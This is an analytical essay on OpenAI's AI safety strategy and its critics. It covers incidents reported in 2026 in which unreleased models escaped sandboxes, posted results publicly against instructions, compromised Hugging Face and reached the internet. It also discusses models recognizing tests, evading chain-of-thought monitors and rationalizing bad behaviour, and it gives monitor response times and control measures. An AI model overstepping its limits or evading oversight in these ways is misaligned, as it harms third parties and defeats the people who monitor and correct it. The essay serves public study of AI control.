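The best-known case against learning through deployment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before and the time after AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone and resist correction. They argue that alignment methods have to work the first time they are used on an AI that powerful. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *a non review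 of if anyone builds it everyone dies* described the difference as between failures that people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if AI reaches that level gradually, the lessons learned beforehand still have to hold afterward.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares making superintelligence safe to a Mars probe mission that failed. The probe flew for 330 days and fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked through a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers build each probe for a new mission, so it can fail in ways they have not seen before, and they cannot bring it back for repair. The analogy is imperfect because developers can study many weaker AIs first, but no test on a weaker AI reproduces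 the situation of a system that could take over if it tried.

The argument depends on such a system appearing. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the idea to the first point, if any, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. If other safeguards kept every AI below that level, people could keep learning from mistakes. A Lawfare review judged the book's central thesis unproven because Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. These are fair objections to the book's prediction of extinction, but they weaken the third premise much less, because people would still have to rely on lessons from weaker systems when a mistake might be permanent. OpenAI comes close to accepting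 this in its November rule against deploying superintelligence without robust alignment and control.

Developers also have to be able to see failures, which becomes harder as models learn to recognize tests, as they did in OpenAI's anti-scheming study. If a system behaved well only when watched, developers would draw the wrong conclusions at each step.

Defense in depth is OpenAI's answer to the chance that any single method fails. The March statement compares it to the layered protections used in aerospace and nuclear power. How much the layers help depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI produces 1,000 dangerous failures, and each of three safeguards misses 10% of them:

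| How the three safeguards fail | Failures that get past all three |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%) |
| Independently, except that 10 of the 1,000 failures defeat every safeguard | About 11 in 1,000 (1.1%) |
| On exactly the same failures | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |

In the middle case, a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the 10 shared failures would get past it too. thezvi expects a capable, misaligned AI to cause this kind of overlap. The skills that let it deceive its testers would also help it evade monitoring and investigation, so he would count the further layers as one extra chance at most. He still favors them, and thinks they work better against misuse and models that behave strangely without malice. OpenAI can also add safeguards that depend less on the model's honesty, such as secure containment, though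 a system with superhuman hacking skills might defeat those too.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the March statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI announced that language model in February 2019 but, citing the danger of misuse, released only a partial version at first and the whole model months later. The March statement presents this as an example of the outsized caution that came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Brundage, who took part in the release, replied that none of the caution rested on that expectation. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step.

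Brundage seems to be right about the history. Altman (2026) later wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI had been nervous because it was unsure how GPT-2 would affect society, and that this nervousness led it to discover iterative deployment. He did not mention a belief in sudden AGI. He did call the worry misplaced in retrospect, but thezvi persuasively answers that nobody knew beforehand that GPT-2 would turn out to be harmless, and that the point of a gradual release is to find out while the developer can still turn the model off.

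Brundage worried more about what the company would learn from the story. He thought it presented concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". It makes sense to demand less proof of danger before holding back a system that might escape correction, because the results of too little caution could be irreversible, while too much caution with GPT-2 meant a delay of a few months.

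OpenAI has addressed part of this criticism elsewhere. In March it wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. In 2026 Altman promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence came in, which is the burden of proof Brundage wanted. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. But neither the March statement nor Altman's essay sets a level of doubt about alignment at which OpenAI would refuse to release a model.

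Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful behavior before anyone had fully mitigated it. He called the approach reckless experimentation on the public. OpenAI had promised to test models before release as well as after. Still, it can learn from real use only if some problems reach users, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad those problems could be.

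### Human control under competition

OpenAI's plan for keeping people in control treats AI as something people can direct, supervise and switch off. thezvi called this the "mere tool" assumption and said it was his biggest disagreement with the company. He argued that users will give AI goals, turn it into agents, and remove people from a process once they no longer contribute to it. A firm that kept people involved would lose ground to competitors that didn't. Humanity could then gradually lose control even if every AI did what its user wanted.

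OpenAI had described the release of ChatGPT as either a setback or a learning opportunity for safety, depending on whether one expected sudden or continuous progress, but thezvi thought its main effects were to set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and to turn OpenAI into a product company. A developer can learn about safety from a release that also leaves everyone less time to apply the lessons.

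OpenAI can answer that human control is a design goal, not a forecast, and the March statement proposes remote monitoring and reliable fail-safes for systems that operate on their own. These measures would not stop a customer from preferring a competitor's less restricted product. The November statement better addresses the objection because it calls for shared safety principles among the leading labs and ways to reduce race dynamics. By September 2026 Pachocki had conceded part of thezvi's case, writing that people may be used to thinking of AI as tools but that some agents will pursue their own objectives.

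### Whether incrementalism replaced a dedicated program

Some of OpenAI's critics suspect that learning through deployment replaced research on superintelligence. They seemed to get new evidence in February 2026, when Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other groups. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

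OpenAI created this team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Despite its name, it was not a second superalignment team. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes OpenAI's description of the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI. According to Data Phoenix, the team was also responsible for keeping OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission. OpenAI called the team's closure a routine reorganization and said the members had moved to similar work, but didn't disclose their assignments. OpenAI lost a group that could ask whether the company was living up to its mission, but the closure is weak evidence that technical alignment research stopped.

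That research continued. OpenAI wrote in *Hello World*, the first post on a research blog it started after the November statement, that it had dedicated alignment and safety teams and that many other teams shared the work. In *Announcing*, a post about the blog, a member of the alignment team wrote that they had found more safety research inside OpenAI than they expected when they joined in January 2025. As an employee, the writer is not a neutral source, but the anti-scheming study is a public example of such work. Altman wrote in 2026 that iterative deployment was not "our only safety strategy" and that OpenAI had to keep working on technical alignment.

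The stronger criticism is that OpenAI gave up a program outsiders could hold it to. In 2023 OpenAI set a deadline and pledged compute, but its March and November 2025 statements contain no comparable commitments.

Frequent reorganization has also made the work harder to follow from outside, and perhaps harder to do, since people need to stay long enough to apply what they learned from one system to the next. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that Achiam had left, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. It also cited a *Wired* report of a messy reorganization of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin,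 saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

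## What OpenAI said after its 2026 safety incidents

In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models repeatedly acted outside their limits during internal use and testing. OpenAI first presented these incidents as support for iterative deployment. By the end of November it was proposing limits on how capable any lab's models should become until people could monitor them better.

### Failures before release

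OpenAI had built a model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. In May it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model got out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them on the public site GitHub.

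OpenAI paused staff access to the model and wrote new tests based on the model's failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), the company concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Limited, monitored use had exposed problems that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company had addressed them before giving more people access.

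The evidence that the new safeguards work is modest. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, missing only minor cases. But the company had designed them in response to those same failures, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch new ones. OpenAI also could not undo the GitHub post. It closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the technique, and six later record-setting entries on the same benchmark cited it. The leak did no harm because it revealed only a better way to train a small language model.

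The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more serious. In July, OpenAI said its models had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company did not mention this in its July 20 post.

This incident supports the opposite interpretation of the summer's events. Heath (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model that escaped was unreleased. Releasing a model in stages does not protect anyone from harm the model does during testing. OpenAI can answer that internal use is an early stage of deployment, and the July 20 post treats it that way. That is reasonable, but it means the precautions have to start in training.

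### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI began to tighten those precautions in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

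OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, and had missed some runs in which a model could use tools. In the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the alert was among the most serious, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system first flagged a problem.

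OpenAI said its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20% it pledged to superalignment in 2023. The company expected models to do most security work soon, which would let its safeguards grow stronger along with the systems they guard, in line with its March 2025 principle of "methods that scale".

Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to the same Axios article. That claim is hard to reconcile with the recent cyber incidents at every major lab, which the article also mentions. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping.

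The measures OpenAI announced in August, including stronger network isolation, did not prevent another failure. In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, the company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

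Pachocki published his essay "An Alien Mind" on September 6, between the two pauses. He distinguishes *goal alignment*, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it was given, from *value alignment*, whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. An agent that hacks another company to do well on a test may be pursuing its goal faithfully, but it is not acting on good values. He considers value alignment the more important problem in the long run.

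Pachocki thinks the fundamental difficulty is generalization. Developers can train a model on only some of the situations it will face, and smarter models work in settings less and less like their training, often among many other AIs. Their values also have to hold whether or not they believe people are watching. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when a model's values will hold in this way, and Pachocki doubts that researchers can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore argues that being able to check whether alignment training has worked may be even more important than the training itself.

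Pachocki finds a weakness in each of the two main kinds of training:

- *Rewarding behavior that follows a specification* works very well in ordinary cases but can fail in situations the training did not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.
- *Building on what a model learned in pretraining*, for example by adding texts that encourage good behavior, can give a model generally good habits of thought. But if developers then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. Pachocki suspects this happened in recent incidents with another company's model.

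Combining the two methods may not solve the problem, because the reinforcement learning that makes a model more capable can also weaken what it learned in pretraining.

OpenAI mainly counted on chain-of-thought monitoring to check its training. If training rewards only the results of a model's reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the reasoning itself. Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from working through problems in writing, so an observer can see much of what the model uses that added ability for. OpenAI hid the first o1 model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had also called the method promising in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

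By September 2026, OpenAI could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and better pretraining let them do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki added that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer cleanly separate the reasoning it leaves unsupervised from the behavior it trains.

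Pachocki hopes to repair chain-of-thought monitoring and combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. He does not claim that these methods will be ready in time, and he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

### Automating alignment research

Pachocki's long-term answer resembles the 2023 superalignment plan. OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and look for ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. One important difference is that this researcher would also be central to OpenAI's effort to stay at the frontier. Pachocki writes that the company directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay there, but he doubts that greatly speeding up the field is the right choice for researchers collectively.

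Part of this plan is already under way. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents handled so much troubleshooting that several teams stopped holding office hours for it. But people still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

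Pachocki's essay also gives a reason to doubt that alignment research will speed up as much as other research. Current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. An experiment that makes training cheaper produces a clear number, unlike an argument that a future system will stay honest. The 2022 plan assumed that people could evaluate such work much more easily than produce it, but this remains unproven. If automation speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, OpenAI's alignment work could fall further behind even while moving faster than ever.

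Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks the best argument for moving quickly is that people will need strong, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, but he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. The argument also depends on progress in alignment, because a defensive AI is useful only to the extent that it can be trusted.

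Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card supports this, although testers could not rule out that Astra behaved better because it recognized that it was being tested. Pachocki also warns that progress on alignment that carries over to new situations may not be sufficiently faster than progress in general intelligence.

### Conditions on development

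In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

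A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants to proceed, as Brundage wanted. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. OpenAI has no theory of generalization that would let it predict a model's behavior in new situations the way an aircraft engineer can predict how a wing will behave under a given load.

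*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is more concrete. It sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), and OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is an improvement on August's half-hour deadlines, but the 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order, so the faster halt does not help if the monitors miss the problem.

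Outside assessors could check whether OpenAI's safeguards are as good as it believes. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, but Apollo had only three days. In August OpenAI said it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed. In September Pachocki went further and called for widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Unlike OpenAI's current testers, who can only report what they find, an assessor with the power to enforce standards could stop a run.

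### Perplexity as a common measure

If labs are to slow down at the same point, they need a way to tell when they have reached it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, proposed *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *n* tokens, the calculation starts from the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

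log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the tokens

This average is also called the cross-entropy loss, and lower values mean better predictions. The conversions below use natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning, so perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code.

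| Point on OpenAI's curve | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.48 |
| Models began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | about 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. He does not know which abilities will appear in the next range, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current ways of auditing alignment to work less well there. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Davidmanheim (2026)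 quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

A limit of this kind has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it also captures gains from using compute more efficiently. It may also track how hard a model is to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. If so, falling perplexity is a useful warning that a chain of thought is about to become less informative, even when nobody can predict the model's other capabilities.

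Comparing labs is harder. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. In an invented example, two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, so their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Labs could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

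Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool. He also cautioned that the two companies' values are not comparable because each uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), though the shapes of the curves can be compared.

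Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity captures only pretraining and misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, lists the examples he gave from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. He also thought that labs could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

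OpenAI's curve supports his point for those years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected the arrival of reasoning models. But Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful, partly because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3 (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

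Kaplan's last objection, the most worrying for safety, is that labs may do more reinforcement learning if they limit only pretraining, and he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki's September essay also supports this concern. He warned that heavy training on hard objectives can teach a model to rationalize bad behavior.

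The two scientists partly agree. Pachocki wanted "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and Kaplan would keep loss while also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan's list is the better basis for a limit because it includes the dangers the limit is meant to control. Perplexity would still be useful as an early warning because a lab can measure it before later training begins.

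### The limits proposed on November 30

Altman and Brockman turned the idea into company policy in a post on November 30. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, they proposed two principles. Developers should limit how far future systems exceed human abilities, adjusting those limits as confidence in safety improves and people's capabilities grow. They should also have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model.

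The proposal specifies neither a numerical limit nor who would enforce it. The lack of a number is a particular problem because the limit is defined by human abilities, and models far exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others. Pachocki had written in September that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that it was becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a model is. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, and he did not propose it as the limit.

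Mowshowitz reports that Altman, on the question of enforcement, pointed to the White House Accord, under which labs had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. The accord gives labs a place to negotiate, but someone would still have to decide whether a lab had passed a check and what would happen if it went ahead anyway. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. This is a good reason to want common rules, but it also gives every lab a reason to interpret a vague threshold in its own favor.
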